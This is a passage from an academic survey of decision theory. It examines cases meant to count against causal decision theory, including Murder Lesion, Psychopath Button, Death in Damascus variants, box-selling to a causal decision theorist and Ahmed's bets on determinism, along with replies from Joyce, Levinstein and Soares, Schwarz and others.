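Let p be Mary's credence that she has the lesion. Shooting can't give her the lesion or cure it, so CDT uses the same p for both acts. Refraining is worth 0, and shooting is worth p × (−30) + (1 − p) × 10 = 10 − 40p. CDT favours shooting when p is below 0.25. Before she decides, p is 0.2, so shooting is worth 2.

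If she decides to shoot, however, she joins a group in which 16 people out of 24 have the lesion. Her credence p rises to two-thirds, and shooting is now worth about −16.7. If she decides to refrain, p falls to about 0.05, and shooting would be worth about 7.9. The case is unstable because whichever act she decides on, the other then looks better. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, two-boxing is $1,000 better whatever the agent believes about the box. Joyce shows the difference by supposing that a near miss would make Alfred slightly milder for a day, so that missing had utility 1. Shooting would then be worth 10 − 9p, and Mary should shoot whatever the value of p.

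In Psychopath Button, Paul can press a button that would kill all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without psychopaths, but he would much rather live among them than die. He is confident that only a psychopath would press the button, though pressing it doesn't make anyone a psychopath. Suppose that getting rid of psychopaths is worth 5 to him and dying is worth −100. If q is his credence that he is a psychopath, pressing is worth 5 − 100q and refraining is worth 0. At q = 0.01, pressing is worth 4, so CDT favours it. But if learning that he had pressed would raise q to 0.99, pressing would then be worth −94.

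Egan thinks causal decision theorists wanted to capture the advice "do what you expect will bring about the best results". Their formula instead selects the act with the best expected results given the agent's initial view of what her acts would cause. The two usually agree, but they differ when the act is itself evidence about what it will cause. He traces the problem to CDT's ignoring what an act merely indicates, the same feature that made it attractive in the Smoking Lesion. The evidence in that case concerns a cancer that the agent will get or avoid whether or not she smokes, while Mary's evidence concerns the damage her own shot would do, which seems much more relevant to whether she should fire it.

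Egan also gives some starker examples. Suppose nobody can change the past, and a time traveller wants a document that was lost in the fire at the library of Alexandria. She could smuggle the document out beforehand or try to prevent the fire. With good equipment and willing accomplices, she may be confident that she would prevent the fire if she tried, even though she knows that it happened and that any attempt will fail. Similarly, someone who hears from a reliable oracle that a rabid dog will bite her should get vaccinated and wear thick clothes rather than poison her neighbours' dogs. Egan argues that CDT can favour the doomed plan in both cases. Like Ahmed's bet on determinism, these examples depend on controversial judgements about what would have happened if a known fact had been different. Murder Lesion and Psychopath Button don't, so they are better evidence against CDT.

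### Deliberating to an equilibrium

Joyce denies that CDT tells Mary to shoot straight away. He argues that an agent should always evaluate her acts using her current credences, but should act on the result only if those credences reflect all the freely available evidence about what her acts would cause. He compares Mary to a blackjack player who has not yet looked at her face-down card. The player can work out the odds without looking, and they may favour taking another card, but it would be foolish to take one on that basis when she can freely look first.

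The evidence Mary has overlooked is CDT's own evaluation of her options. Joyce's account of how she should take it into consideration runs as follows:

1. Mary works out that shooting is worth 2 and refraining is worth 0.
2. She regards herself as free to do whatever she thinks best, so she becomes more confident that she will shoot.
3. Shooting is evidence of the lesion, so p rises.
4. Shooting is now worth less than before, so she evaluates her options again.

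Suppose that her credence that she will shoot rises from 24% to 30%, and that what each act indicates about the lesion stays the same. Then p rises to about 0.24 and the value of shooting falls to about 0.5. If she becomes 42% confident that she will shoot, p is about 0.31 and shooting is worth −2.4, so her confidence starts to fall. It settles only when p is 0.25, where both acts are worth 0 and she is about 32% confident that she will shoot. This is a *deliberative equilibrium*, a set of credences about her own act that CDT's evaluation no longer changes. According to Joyce, she may then shoot, refrain, or let a random process decide.

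The argument works only if Mary's evaluation is evidence about the lesion. Joyce imagines a version in which it isn't, because a chance device in Mary's brain produces the lesion at the moment of choice one time in five, whatever she is inclined to do. She then learns nothing about the lesion from finding that she favours shooting, and CDT does recommend shooting. But Joyce thinks this is the right answer, because Mary is accepting a gamble with a four-in-five chance of 10 and a one-in-five chance of −30. He also argues that a perfectly rational agent could never have Mary's initial credences. If such an agent saw at once that shooting was her best option, and regarded herself as free to take it, she wouldn't think she would probably refrain.

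Joyce's reply seems to rebut the claim that CDT *requires* Mary to shoot, if CDT includes his rule about using all the evidence. He admits that causal decision theorists, including Lewis, have often written as if only the initial credences mattered. He attributes this to their focus on Newcomb's problem, where the difference doesn't matter.

But the rule may not follow from CDT as naturally as the blackjack example suggests. The player looks at her card because doing so raises her expected winnings. Mary, given her initial credences, has no such reason to keep deliberating. She values shooting at once at 2, and expects that further thought will probably lead her to refrain, which she values at 0. So Joyce has to defend the rule as a requirement on rational belief, which is plausible, and not by appeal to the expected effects of deliberating.

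### Whether indifference is enough

Egan's premise was the intuition that shooting is irrational. Joyce rejects this intuition and accepts that shooting is permissible on his account. He agrees that Mary would be wrong to shoot before thinking the matter through, but thinks she would be equally wrong to refrain before doing so.

Joyce defends this even when the correlation is so strong that fewer than one shooter in a billion would hit Alfred. Shooters almost always miss, but people who refrain almost always pass up an excellent chance to kill a despot. At equilibrium, Mary has a 25% chance of losing 30 if she shoots and a 75% chance of missing out on 10 if she refrains, so her expected loss is 7.5 either way. Joyce suspects that readers still condemn shooting because, with such a strong correlation, they stop thinking of it as a free choice and imagine the lesion moving Mary's finger. If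 so, their intuition is not about a decision, which would undercut it as evidence, though less convincingly for Joyce's original figures, where a third of shooters lack the lesion.

Mary also knows she will regret whatever she does. Joyce thinks foreseen regret matters only when it gives an agent reason now to expect worse results. If an expert tells you that you will bitterly regret eating a certain chilli, you learn that eating it would be unpleasant, which is a reason not to. But Mary's evaluation already takes into account how likely she is to have the lesion. If she shoots, she will believe she probably has it, but she isn't in a position to believe this while both acts are open to her. A critic will find it strange to set aside a belief that Mary knows she would form with better evidence than she has now.

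Some decision theorists would add to CDT a requirement that the chosen act be *ratifiable*, meaning that it still looks best supposing one has decided to do it. This doesn't help Mary choose between shooting and refraining, because neither is ratifiable. The requirement can also lead to bad choices, as Anil Gupta showed with an example that both Egan and Joyce discuss. People inclined to smoke a cigar would be slightly better off with a cigarette, people inclined to smoke a cigarette would be slightly better off with a cigar, and both groups would be much worse off smoking nothing. People inclined to smoke nothing are slightly better off smoking nothing. Smoking nothing is the only ratifiable option, but it would be a foolish choice for someone who is almost certain that she is inclined to smoke either a cigar or a cigarette.

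Unlike ordinary indifference, Mary's persists when shooting is penalised. If shooting and refraining were equally good, fining her 1 unit of utility for firing the gun should make refraining better. But on Joyce's account, she deliberates again, her credence that she will shoot settles at p = 0.225 instead of 0.25, and she is once more indifferent. Shooting remains just as permissible as it was before the fine, so equilibrium doesn't seem to capture the judgement that shooting is a bad idea.

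The same thing happens to Paul. With the utilities above, he reaches equilibrium at q = 0.05, when he is roughly 95% confident that he won't press. *Cheating Death in Damascus* calls this result close to right. But a prediction that he will probably refrain is not a reason to refrain, and Joyce's version of CDT still permits him to press. It would permit pressing even if dying were ten times as bad, as long as refraining left him confident enough that he wasn't a psychopath.

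Aversion to risk might break the tie, since refraining gives Mary 0 for certain and shooting is a gamble. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, argues that in similar cases by Jack Spencer and Ian Wells, CDT recommends the risky option only if the agent is risk-neutral. A causal decision theorist can therefore either adopt a risk-averse version of CDT or attribute the intuition in favour of playing safe to irrational risk aversion. Mild risk aversion would not be enough in Murder Lesion, because as Mary leans towards refraining, her credence that she has the lesion falls towards 5%, and at those odds even a fairly cautious person would be tempted to shoot.

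### Evaluating decisions instead of acts

Other defenders of CDT say that it does not evaluate acts like pressing the button. Cantwell (2010), in *On an alleged counter-example to causal decision theory*, treats decision theory as a theory of rational decision making, and points out that a decision can affect what the agent believes before she acts. Wolfgang Schwarz discusses the idea that an agent in an unstable case ought to be undecided, and that decision theory should mainly recommend a state of decision or indecision. This avoids telling Paul to press. But if he has to act, he will also want to know whether to press, and a recommendation to remain undecided doesn't answer that.

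A more detailed reply uses a variant called the Blade Runner's Button, in which Lil can permanently deactivate all androids. She thinks she is almost certainly human, but she knows humans tend not to press such buttons, while androids have subconscious self-destructive tendencies that make them likely to press. With the same numbers as before, pressing is worth 4 at the outset and −94 once she has decided to press.

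The reply assumes that decision theory evaluates the forming of intentions. On the philosopher Michael Bratman's account, someone who forms an intention carries it out unless she reconsiders, and whether she reconsiders is usually a matter of habit. A sensible habit is to reconsider when much more turns out to be at stake than one thought when forming the intention. Lil may start by intending to press, to gain 5. This intention makes her confident that she is an android, so she sees that her life is at stake and reconsiders. CDT now favours refraining, and she changes her mind. This restores her confidence that she is human, but she doesn't reconsider again, because only 5 is now at stake, whereas her life was at stake when she formed the second intention. If she can foresee all this, CDT recommends intending to refrain from the beginning, because intending to press would only waste effort.

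One objection is that people shouldn't reconsider an intention because of a change they foresaw when they formed it, and Lil foresaw that deciding to press would make her think she was an android. But people sometimes should reconsider because of a change they foresaw. For example, a small boy who finds girls repulsive might resolve never to date them, knowing that he will probably feel differently when he is older, but he should still reconsider once his feelings change.

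Unlike Joyce's reply, this one implies that Lil should refrain. However, once she intends to refrain, CDT would favour pressing if she reconsidered. Her habits, which CDT does not evaluate, prevent her from reconsidering. The reply also assumes that she has time to change her mind. If forming the intention to press were enough to set off the button, it would be too late to change her mind, and CDT would face the original problem.

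### From Newcomb's problem to the button

Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, argues that Egan's cases add nothing to the case against CDT. If Newcomb's problem doesn't already refute the theory, he says, neither do they. His later article *Push the Button* supplies an argument for this, which Noonan, in *Two Boxing Is Not the Rational Option*, restates in detail. It takes a two-boxer to Psychopath Button in four steps:

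1. Paul can press a Blue Button or refrain. The Blue Button kills all psychopaths and costs a small fee, say 1. Pressing it is no evidence of being a psychopath, so at q = 0.01 it is worth 3, and he should press it.
2. Paul must press either the Blue Button or a Death's Head Button. The Death's Head Button also kills all psychopaths and is free, but it is mostly psychopaths who press it. Whether or not he is a psychopath, he does better by 1 if he presses the Death's Head Button. This has the structure of Newcomb's problem, so a two-boxer should say that he ought to press it.
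3. Paul can press either button or refrain. The Blue Button is still better than refraining, and the Death's Head Button is still better than the Blue Button. So unless all three options are irrational, pressing the Death's Head Button is rational.
4. Someone takes away the Blue Button, which leaves Egan's case. Removing an inferior option can't make a rational option irrational, so Paul may rationally press the Death's Head Button.

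A two-boxer is most likely to question the third step. According to CDT, pressing the Blue Button is worth 4 − 100q, so it is better than refraining only if q is below 0.04. If Paul is about to press the Death's Head Button, q is close to 0.99 and refraining is better than pressing either button. Noonan acknowledges that an agent in this position would rank the options that way, but replies that the new button doesn't change the choice between the Blue Button and refraining, so the original reason for preferring the Blue Button remains. But a causal decision theorist who thinks the right choice depends on one's credences at the end of deliberation has no reason to accept this reply. For her, all three options are unstable, and no fixed ranking carries over to Egan's case.

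Noonan accepts Ahmed's argument that if two-boxing is rational, so is pressing the button, but he uses it against two-boxing. Since pressing the button isn't rational, he argues, two-boxing isn't either. His other example, Newcomb's Firebomb, also comes from Egan. The opaque box certainly contains $1,000,000, along with a firebomb. Taking the other box, which contains $1,000, sets off the bomb if the predictor expected the agent to take both. CDT favours taking both boxes as long as the agent is more than 99.9% confident that the bomb won't go off. But if she does take both, she will almost certainly destroy the million.

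Noonan also gives a reason, apart from the intuition, to think that pressing the button is irrational. A two-boxer can say, before and after choosing, that she will get more than she would by taking one box. But if Paul decides to press, he will have to admit that refraining would have been better. The only aim that could justify pressing is to survive in a world without psychopaths, and he is virtually certain that this won't happen whatever he does, so it would be irrational to give up an acceptable life in pursuit of it.

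This is a good explanation of what is wrong with pressing, but it makes Noonan's conclusion about Newcomb's problem harder to accept, because it identifies a reason for two-boxing that doesn't apply to pressing the button. A two-boxer who refuses to press can cite that difference to reject Ahmed's argument and keep her view of Newcomb's problem.

Williamson (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths*, defends pressing the button. He grants that CDT recommends an act that will almost certainly kill Paul, but argues that causal decision theorists can justify it with what they already say about Newcomb's problem. He uses another case, the Two Button Defense, to show why following CDT here is reasonable, and he thinks philosophers have put too much weight on pre-theoretic intuitions about such cases. But if intuitions of this kind deserve little weight, defenders of CDT can rely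 much less on the Smoking Lesion as an objection to EDT. William MacAskill instead explains the intuitions by the agent's uncertainty about which decision theory is correct.

### What functional decision theory recommends

FDT's verdict on Psychopath Button depends on whether being a psychopath depends on the output of the agent's decision procedure. Levinstein and Soares suggest in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that it does. On their preferred reading, a psychopath is simply someone disposed to act in certain ways in certain circumstances, and those dispositions depend on how she makes decisions. Even if everyone is born either a psychopath or not, an agent whose procedure returned "press" would have been born a psychopath. On this reading, pressing is worth about −94 with the numbers above, so the FDT agent always refrains, without having to evaluate her options repeatedly.

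Murder Lesion is harder for FDT. The obvious approach is to take CDT's causal graph and replace the node for Mary's act with one for her decision procedure. The lesion then influences the procedure but does not depend on it, so changing the procedure's output doesn't change the probability of the lesion, and FDT gives the same answer as CDT. Levinstein and Soares blame CDT's mistakes on its neglect of subjunctive dependence, and this diagnosis would look wrong if FDT took account of subjunctive dependence and still mishandled Murder Lesion. They therefore discuss the case as an alleged counterexample to FDT.

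They answer that this graph is incoherent. FDT is a fixed function from an agent's credences, utilities and picture of the situation to an act. A lesion can't change what that function returns for a given input, just as a fault in a calculator can't change the sum of two numbers. If the lesion affects whether people shoot, it must do so in some other way, such as by preventing them from acting on their reasoning. The story doesn't specify how, so for FDT the case is incomplete.

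Levinstein and Soares fill in the details in one possible way. Some people automatically shoot, others automatically refrain, and the rest do what FDT recommends. The lesion makes people more likely to be automatic shooters but doesn't affect whether their reasoning is in control. These figures for 100 people fit their description:

| | Has the lesion | Lacks the lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Shoots automatically | 16 | 8 |
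| Refrains automatically | 2 | 64 |
| Does what FDT recommends | 2 | 8 |

If FDT recommends refraining, 16 people with the lesion and 8 without it shoot, as in Joyce's version. But FDT's recommendation affects only the ten people in the bottom row. If they shoot, two miss and eight hit, for an average payoff of 2. If they refrain, they get 0, so FDT recommends shooting. Mary doesn't know which row she is in. If y is the chance that she acts automatically, shooting raises her expected payoff by 2 − 2y, or 0.2 with these figures.

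Admittedly, people who shoot in this case do badly on average. Eighteen miss and sixteen hit, for an average of about −11.2. Levinstein and Soares reply that this is due to factors outside FDT's control. That seems fair for the automatic shooters, but they don't accept a similar defense of CDT. They object that when the correlation is nearly perfect, CDT agents in equilibrium shoot about a quarter of the time and average −7.5. It seems irrational, they say, to do predictably worse than people who never shoot. But a causal decision theorist can blame the lesion for this, just as Levinstein and Soares do.

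Their version of the case also doesn't favour FDT over CDT. Mary's reasoning gives her no evidence about the lesion, since people with the lesion are as likely as others to be in the group whose reasoning counts. Her reasoning is therefore like Joyce's chance device, and on his account CDT also recommends shooting. Someone who shares Egan's intuition will probably think both theories are wrong, because if Mary found herself shooting, she would still be more likely than not to have the lesion.

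Levinstein and Soares say they know of no version of Murder Lesion that creates a problem for FDT, but they note that one could model Psychopath Button in the same way. Psychopathy would then sometimes bypass a person's reasoning and would not depend on it. By the same calculation, an FDT agent who thought she was probably not a psychopath would press the button. This reading fits the Blade Runner's Button especially well, because whether Lil is an android depends on how she was built, and androids press because of tendencies they aren't aware of. FDT therefore seems to recommend that she press. If pressing is irrational for her, the case counts against FDT as well as CDT.

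## Choices that causal decision theory makes at a foreseeable loss

Before Paul decides whether to press the button, he thinks he is probably not a psychopath, so a defender of CDT can say that pressing has good expected results given his beliefs at the time. That reply is much harder to give when the agent can see from the start that following CDT will leave her worse off than doing something else would. Critics of CDT have devised several such cases. Some involve a predictor the agent knows to be reliable, and others involve laws of nature that determine what she will do.

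### Death in Damascus

In the version of Death in Damascus given in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Death tells a traveller in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. If she and Death are in different cities tomorrow, she will live, which is worth $1,000 to her. Death chose his city yesterday and can't change it, but he predicts her choices perfectly, and she knows all of this.

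| | Death is in Damascus | Death is in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | $0 | $1,000 |
| Flee to Aleppo | $999 | −$1 |

Let d be her credence that Death is in Damascus. Her choice can't affect where he is, so CDT uses the same d for both acts:

- staying: d × $0 + (1 − d) × $1,000 = $1,000 − $1,000d
- fleeing: d × $999 + (1 − d) × (−$1) = $1,000d − $1

Because Death is a perfect predictor, d is also her credence that she will stay. If she starts out 90% confident of staying, staying is worth $100 and fleeing is worth $899. This difference makes her more confident that she will flee, which makes fleeing look worse. On Joyce's account of deliberation, her credences settle when the two values are equal. This happens when $1,000 − $1,000d = $1,000d − $1, so d = 1,001/2,000 = 0.5005. Each option is then worth $499.50, and Joyce says she may take either.

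She will die and end up with nothing whether she stays or flees, but fleeing also costs her a dollar. CDT's figure of $499.50 comes from giving about half the weight to outcomes in which Death goes to the wrong city, though she is certain that he won't. Levinstein and Soares ask why she should ever pay the dollar. The small size of the fare matters little. If fleeing cost $500, her credences would settle at d = 0.75, both options would be worth $250, and Joyce would still permit her to pay the $500 to flee to Aleppo, where she would die.

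The usual defence is that a good enough predictor can make every option regrettable. Whether she stays or flees, she will know that she would have lived if she had done the other. No decision theory can find her an act that she won't regret, so it is unfair to blame CDT for this. That seems right about her death, but it doesn't explain why CDT permits her to pay the fare. Someone who knows that she will die wherever she goes has a reason to save her money. Still, CDT only permits this mistake, and on Arntzenius's view it doesn't even do that. A case in which CDT forbids the sensible option would be a stronger objection.

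### A coin that Death cannot predict

Ahmed supplied such a case, which Levinstein and Soares call Random Coin. Fleeing is now free, but a man named Rhinehart offers to sell the traveller a truly random coin for $1. If she buys it, the coin decides which city she goes to. Death can predict whether she will buy the coin, but not how it will land. If she doesn't buy it, he will predict her choice of city perfectly, as before.

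| | Death is in Damascus | Death is in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | $0 | $1,000 |
| Flee to Aleppo | $1,000 | $0 |
| Buy the coin | $499 on average | $499 on average |

Wherever Death is, the coin has a 50% chance of sending her to the other city, so buying it is worth 0.5 × $1,000 − $1 = $499. Staying is worth $1,000 × (1 − d) and fleeing is worth $1,000 × d. These add up to $1,000, so at least one of them is worth $500 or more. Under CDT, she should therefore not buy the coin, even for one cent, whatever her credences are and however long she deliberates. Yet she knows she has a 50% chance of surviving if she buys it and no chance if she doesn't.

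A causal decision theorist can point out that the coin doesn't move Death. The traveller can already choose either city for free, and one of them is safe. A friend who knew where Death was would tell her to keep her dollar and choose the safe one. Two-boxers appeal to a similar friend in Newcomb's problem, and the appeal is effective there because the friend would give the same advice whatever she saw in the box, so the agent can follow it without hearing it. But here the friend would say "stay" in one case and "flee" in the other. The traveller can't follow that advice without knowing where Death is, and if she guesses, Death will have foreseen her guess.

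She would also regret buying the coin. Suppose that Death is equally likely to be in either city if he expects her to buy it. Once she decides to buy, she will think that going straight to either city would have been worth $500, so she will regret spending the dollar. If she decides to stay instead, she will think that fleeing would have been worth $1,000. She would regret any option, but it would be strange to give up a 50% chance of living to avoid regretting a dollar. So this defence does not answer the intuition that she should buy the coin.

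Levinstein and Soares find it hard to believe that even committed defenders of CDT would refuse the coin if they were in this situation. But they admit that the case counts only against some versions of the theory, such as Joyce's and Arntzenius's, and that another version might recommend buying it.

### Death on Olympus

Their own case, Death on Olympus, is meant to work against every standard version of causal decision theory. The traveller can stay in Damascus, go to Aleppo for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. If Death meets her, she dies. If he goes somewhere else, she lives forever, which is worth $1,000 to her. Anyone who dies on Olympus gets to talk to the gods afterwards, which is worth $1,501. After the cost of the climb, dying there is worth $500 and surviving there is worth −$1.

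| | Death is in Aleppo | Death is in Damascus | Death is on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Death will again be wherever she goes, so she will get $500 if she climbs and nothing if she goes to either city. According to both EDT and FDT, she should climb. But both cities causally dominate Olympus, since wherever Death is, each gives a better result than climbing. Even if she becomes certain that she will climb, and so certain that Death is on Olympus, climbing is worth $500 under CDT and either city is worth $1,000, so no equilibrium of her deliberation includes climbing. Levinstein and Soares know of only one version of CDT that might be an exception, Spohn's, which one-boxes.

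The case is so general because it closely resembles Newcomb's problem. If the road to Aleppo is closed, staying in Damascus is worth either $0 or $1,000, climbing is worth either −$1 or $500, and staying is better wherever Death is. People whom Death expects to climb have the better prospects, just as people whom the predictor expects to take one box get the million. A two-boxer who understood the comparison would stay in Damascus and insist, as Schwarz does in *On Functional Decision Theory*, that people who choose rationally can end up poorer.

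This defence is a little weaker when the road to Aleppo is open again. A two-boxer can say she did as well as she could with the boxes in front of her. The traveller who stays in Damascus can't say this, because she knows she would have lived forever if she had gone to Aleppo. But she can still say that climbing would have been worse than either. Death on Olympus therefore refutes CDT only if it is irrational to follow causal dominance at a foreseeable loss, which the two sides already dispute in Newcomb's problem. Levinstein and Soares hoped to avoid that dispute with unstable cases. Random Coin avoids it better, though it leaves more room to revise CDT.

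### Selling boxes to a causal decision theorist

Another complaint about these stories is that Death gives the traveller only bad prospects, so it is hard to say how much of her loss is due to her decision theory. Two-boxers make the same complaint about Newcomb's problem, saying that they were never offered the money they failed to win. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) describe a case in which the agent could walk away.

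A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may buy at most one. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. So if she expected him to buy the first box, only the second contains money, and if she expected him to buy nothing, both do. The buyer and seller both believe that her prediction has a 75% chance of being right, and he can't randomise his choice in a way that she can't predict.

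If he buys a box, there is a 25% chance that it contains $3. Its contents are worth $0.75 on average, so he loses $0.25 on average. EDT recommends buying nothing, which avoids the loss, and Oesterheld and Conitzer believe that FDT does too.

CDT tells him to buy. Let p₁ and p₂ be his credences that the seller predicted he would buy the first box and the second box, and let p₀ be his credence that she predicted he would buy neither. These add up to 1. Then:

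- His credence that the first box is full is p₀ + p₂.
- His credence that the second box is full is p₀ + p₁.
- Together these come to 2p₀ + p₁ + p₂ = 1 + p₀, which is at least 1.

So there must be at least one box that he is at least 50% confident is full. Under CDT, the contents of that box are worth at least $1.50 to him, so he expects a net gain of at least $0.50 from buying it. As in Random Coin, this is true whatever his credences are, so further deliberation won't help him. Once he has paid, he will agree with the seller that the box he has bought is probably empty and worth less than a dollar.

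The seller needs to be only slightly better than chance, which weakens the objection that no one could predict a causal decision theorist well enough. Suppose that she is right 55% of the time and puts $2.10 in a box instead of $3. CDT then values one of the boxes at $1.05 or more, but the buyer receives only 45% of $2.10 on average, which is about $0.95. People are often this predictable even when they have good reason not to be. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds of rock-paper-scissors by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost.

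If the buyer had a coin that the seller couldn't predict, he could use it to choose a box and would probably make money. But CDT never gives him a reason to prefer tossing it. At best he is indifferent between the boxes, and he could just as well break the tie alphabetically, which would make him predictable again. The seller can also discourage tossing by emptying both boxes if she sees him use a coin. Tossing is then worth about −$1, so CDT recommends picking a box without the coin, and he loses money as before.

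Here too, the predictor can make every option regrettable, so none of the buyer's three options is ratifiable. If he declines, he will think that the seller probably expected him to decline, and so that both boxes are probably full. If her mistakes are evenly divided, each box contains $2.63 on average and costs only $1, so he will believe that either box would have been a bargain.

This is a fair reply to anyone who objects that the buyer will regret buying a box. A simpler objection is that he knows he will lose money on average if he buys one and keep all his money if he doesn't. He would regret passing up a bargain, but the boxes are bargains only when people don't buy them. Most people would decline, and they could explain why without mentioning regret or causation.

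The word "expect" is ambiguous in Egan's rule against doing what one expects to turn out worse. Oesterheld and Conitzer's second version of their case makes it hard to defend causal decision theory by appealing to this ambiguity. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday, and the buyer will choose on Tuesday whether to buy one of the two boxes. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale if he pays her $0.20. He can't commit on Monday to declining both boxes on Tuesday.

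A buyer who follows CDT knows on Monday that he will buy a box on Tuesday if he can, and he evaluates this future purchase as he would anyone else's. He calculates that it will lose him $0.25 on average, so he pays $0.20 to prevent it. He is certain to lose that $0.20, though he could have turned down both offers and lost nothing. Philosophers call a series of offers that guarantees someone a loss a *Dutch book*. This one is possible because he expects to follow CDT on Tuesday. He would also pay if he followed EDT on Monday but knew that he would follow CDT on Tuesday.

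So CDT itself implies on Monday that he should expect to lose money by buying a box, and on Tuesday it recommends buying one. Its defenders can reply that a theory may give different advice at different times without being mistaken. In Newcomb's problem, CDT recommends that an agent commit herself to one-boxing if she can do so before the predictor examines her, and that she take both boxes afterwards. This change is well justified, because her commitment can affect what goes into the box only before the examination. EDT's advice changes in a similar way when both boxes are transparent. But in the seller's case, the prediction has already been made by Monday, and the buyer learns nothing new about it before Tuesday. The only difference is that his choice is now in the present rather than the future. Oesterheld and Conitzer find this change in advice much harder to justify, and it is difficult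 to see what a causal decision theorist could add.

One might instead reject Dutch books as a test of rationality. This would be awkward for anyone who relies on Dutch book arguments to justify maximising expected utility, and they are among the most influential arguments for it. It would also leave the problem with Tuesday's offer, which involves only one choice. A causal decision theorist can still revise CDT, for example by letting the buyer assign several probabilities to a box being full and judge each option by the probability that is worst for that option. But this case is a stronger counterexample to CDT in its usual form than Death on Olympus, because the buyer loses money that was already his and has a harmless alternative.

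### Betting on the past

Some philosophers dismiss cases like these because they think no sensible person would believe in such a predictor, though a seller who predicts with 75% accuracy is not so far-fetched. Ahmed's bets avoid the objection because they involve no predictor. They require only that the agent believe in determinism, as many sensible people do.

Kment discusses one of Ahmed's bets, which *Causal Decision Theory is false* sets out in detail. Billy offers Suzie a bet on P, the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that she now lowers her hand. If she raises her hand, she wins $10 if P is true and loses $1 if it is false. If she lowers it, she wins $1 if P is true and loses $10 if it is false. Suzie believes that the past and the laws determine everything she does, but also that she acts freely,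 at least in the sense that a decision theory should be able to advise her.

She can't affect whether P is true, and raising her hand pays $9 more than lowering it whether or not P is true, so raising it causally dominates. But she knows that she will lose $1 if she raises it and win $1 if she lowers it. Billy could make as much money as he liked by repeating the offer to someone who always raised her hand.

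The argument also redescribes the bets. Suzie could win $10 by raising her hand only if the past and the laws determined that she would lower it and she raised it anyway. That would break the laws. So the payoffs that CDT takes into account are:

| | The laws hold | The laws break |
|---|---|---|
| Raise hand | lose $1 | win $10 |
| Lower hand | win $1 | lose $10 |

Suzie is certain that the laws will hold, yet CDT tells her to bet that they won't.

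The second column matters in CDT because the theory evaluates an act by what would happen if she did it, whether or not she will. Suppose P is true and she is going to lower her hand. On the usual account of what would have happened otherwise, a tiny miracle in her brain would have let her raise it and win $10. Before choosing, she doesn't know whether P is true, so CDT gives this outcome some weight.

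The argument doesn't need strict determinism either. Suppose the laws are probabilistic, and that given those laws, Suzie should be 20% confident in a claim Q about the distant past if she raises her hand and 80% confident in it if she lowers it. Raising her hand wins $3 if Q is true and loses $1 if it is false, while lowering it wins $1 if Q is true and loses $3 if it is false. She then loses $0.20 on average by raising her hand and gains $0.20 on average by lowering it. Under CDT, she should still raise it, because raising it leaves her $2 better off than lowering it whether or not Q is true.

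Jordan Howard Sobel and Joyce reply that Suzie doesn't really have a decision to make. If each state of the world allows only one act, she can find out what she is going to do, but there is nothing for a decision theory to recommend. Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, object that on Sobel's version of this reply, nobody who believes in determinism ever has a decision to make. On Joyce's more careful version, someone deciding whether to take an umbrella has a real choice, because they can divide the possibilities into rain and no rain without mentioning what the laws determine. Suzie can't do this because her winnings depend on what the laws determine.

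It is odd, however, that Suzie should lose her power to choose because someone has offered her money on a question about physics. She doesn't know what she is determined to do, so she can deliberate about it just as the person with the umbrella can. Sandgren and Williamson also imagine two people who both believe that the laws determine their choice. One is almost certain that a particular bet would lose her $100, and the other is almost certain that it would win him $200. It seems clear that she should refuse it and he should accept it, but if neither has a decision to make, we can't advise either of them.

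Schwarz defends CDT differently in *Fixing the Past and the Laws*, where he argues that the way Ahmed presents the bet misleads readers about what Suzie can control. Billy can't inspect the world of 10 million years ago to find out who has won, but he can watch Suzie's hand and work out from that whether P is true. If he settles the bet that way, her winnings depend on what she does with her hand, and CDT agrees that she should lower it.

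Schwarz avoids this problem by removing the bets. Suppose you enjoy raising your hand but, for some reason, strongly prefer that the world 10,000 years ago was in a state that, under a certain system of laws, leads to your lowering it now. According to Schwarz, this is Newcomb's problem again, with the ancient state of the world as the prediction. It would be good news if the world had been in such a state, but you can't change that, so you may as well enjoy raising your hand. His intuition about the case is weak, but it is the opposite of Ahmed's.

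This is quite a good reason to distrust the intuition that Suzie should lower her hand. *Causal Decision Theory is false* reports that everyone asked, in seminars and in pubs, thinks she should lower it, including causal decision theorists, who insist that CDT agrees. Perhaps they were thinking of a version of the case in which it does. The intuition may well survive if an infallible record of the past decides who wins. But the more carefully we separate Suzie's winnings from her movements, the more the case resembles Newcomb's problem, and the less agreement we should expect.

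### Betting on the laws

Schwarz thinks another of Ahmed's cases is a much more serious challenge to CDT. A scientist is about to publish a paper on whether a certain deterministic system of laws, L, governs the universe. She has excellent evidence for L and is almost certain of it. In her conclusion she must either endorse L or deny it. She cares only about being right, which has utility 1, while being wrong has utility 0. Obviously she should endorse L.

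CDT seems to permit her to deny it. On the usual account of what would have happened otherwise, if she had acted differently, the past would have been the same and a small miracle would have broken the laws. Now suppose that she would be right if she endorsed L. There are two possibilities:

1. She will endorse L, and L is true. If she had denied it instead, a miracle would have occurred, so L would have been false and her denial would have been right.
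2. She will deny L. If she had endorsed it, L would have been true, and the past would have been the same as it actually is. That past, together with L, would then have determined that she endorse L. But she actually denies it, so L must actually be false and her denial is right.

So whenever she would be right if she endorsed L, she would also be right if she denied it. Her credence that she would be right if she denied it must therefore be at least as high as her credence that she would be right if she endorsed it. Being right has the same utility in both cases, so CDT can't recommend endorsing L over denying it, however strong her evidence for L is.

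Schwarz (2014), in *Decision-making under determinism*, traces the problem to CDT's requirement that we hold fixed whatever we can't affect, including the distant past and the laws of nature. If determinism is true, the past and the laws together settle what we do, so we can't consistently hold both fixed and suppose that we do something else.

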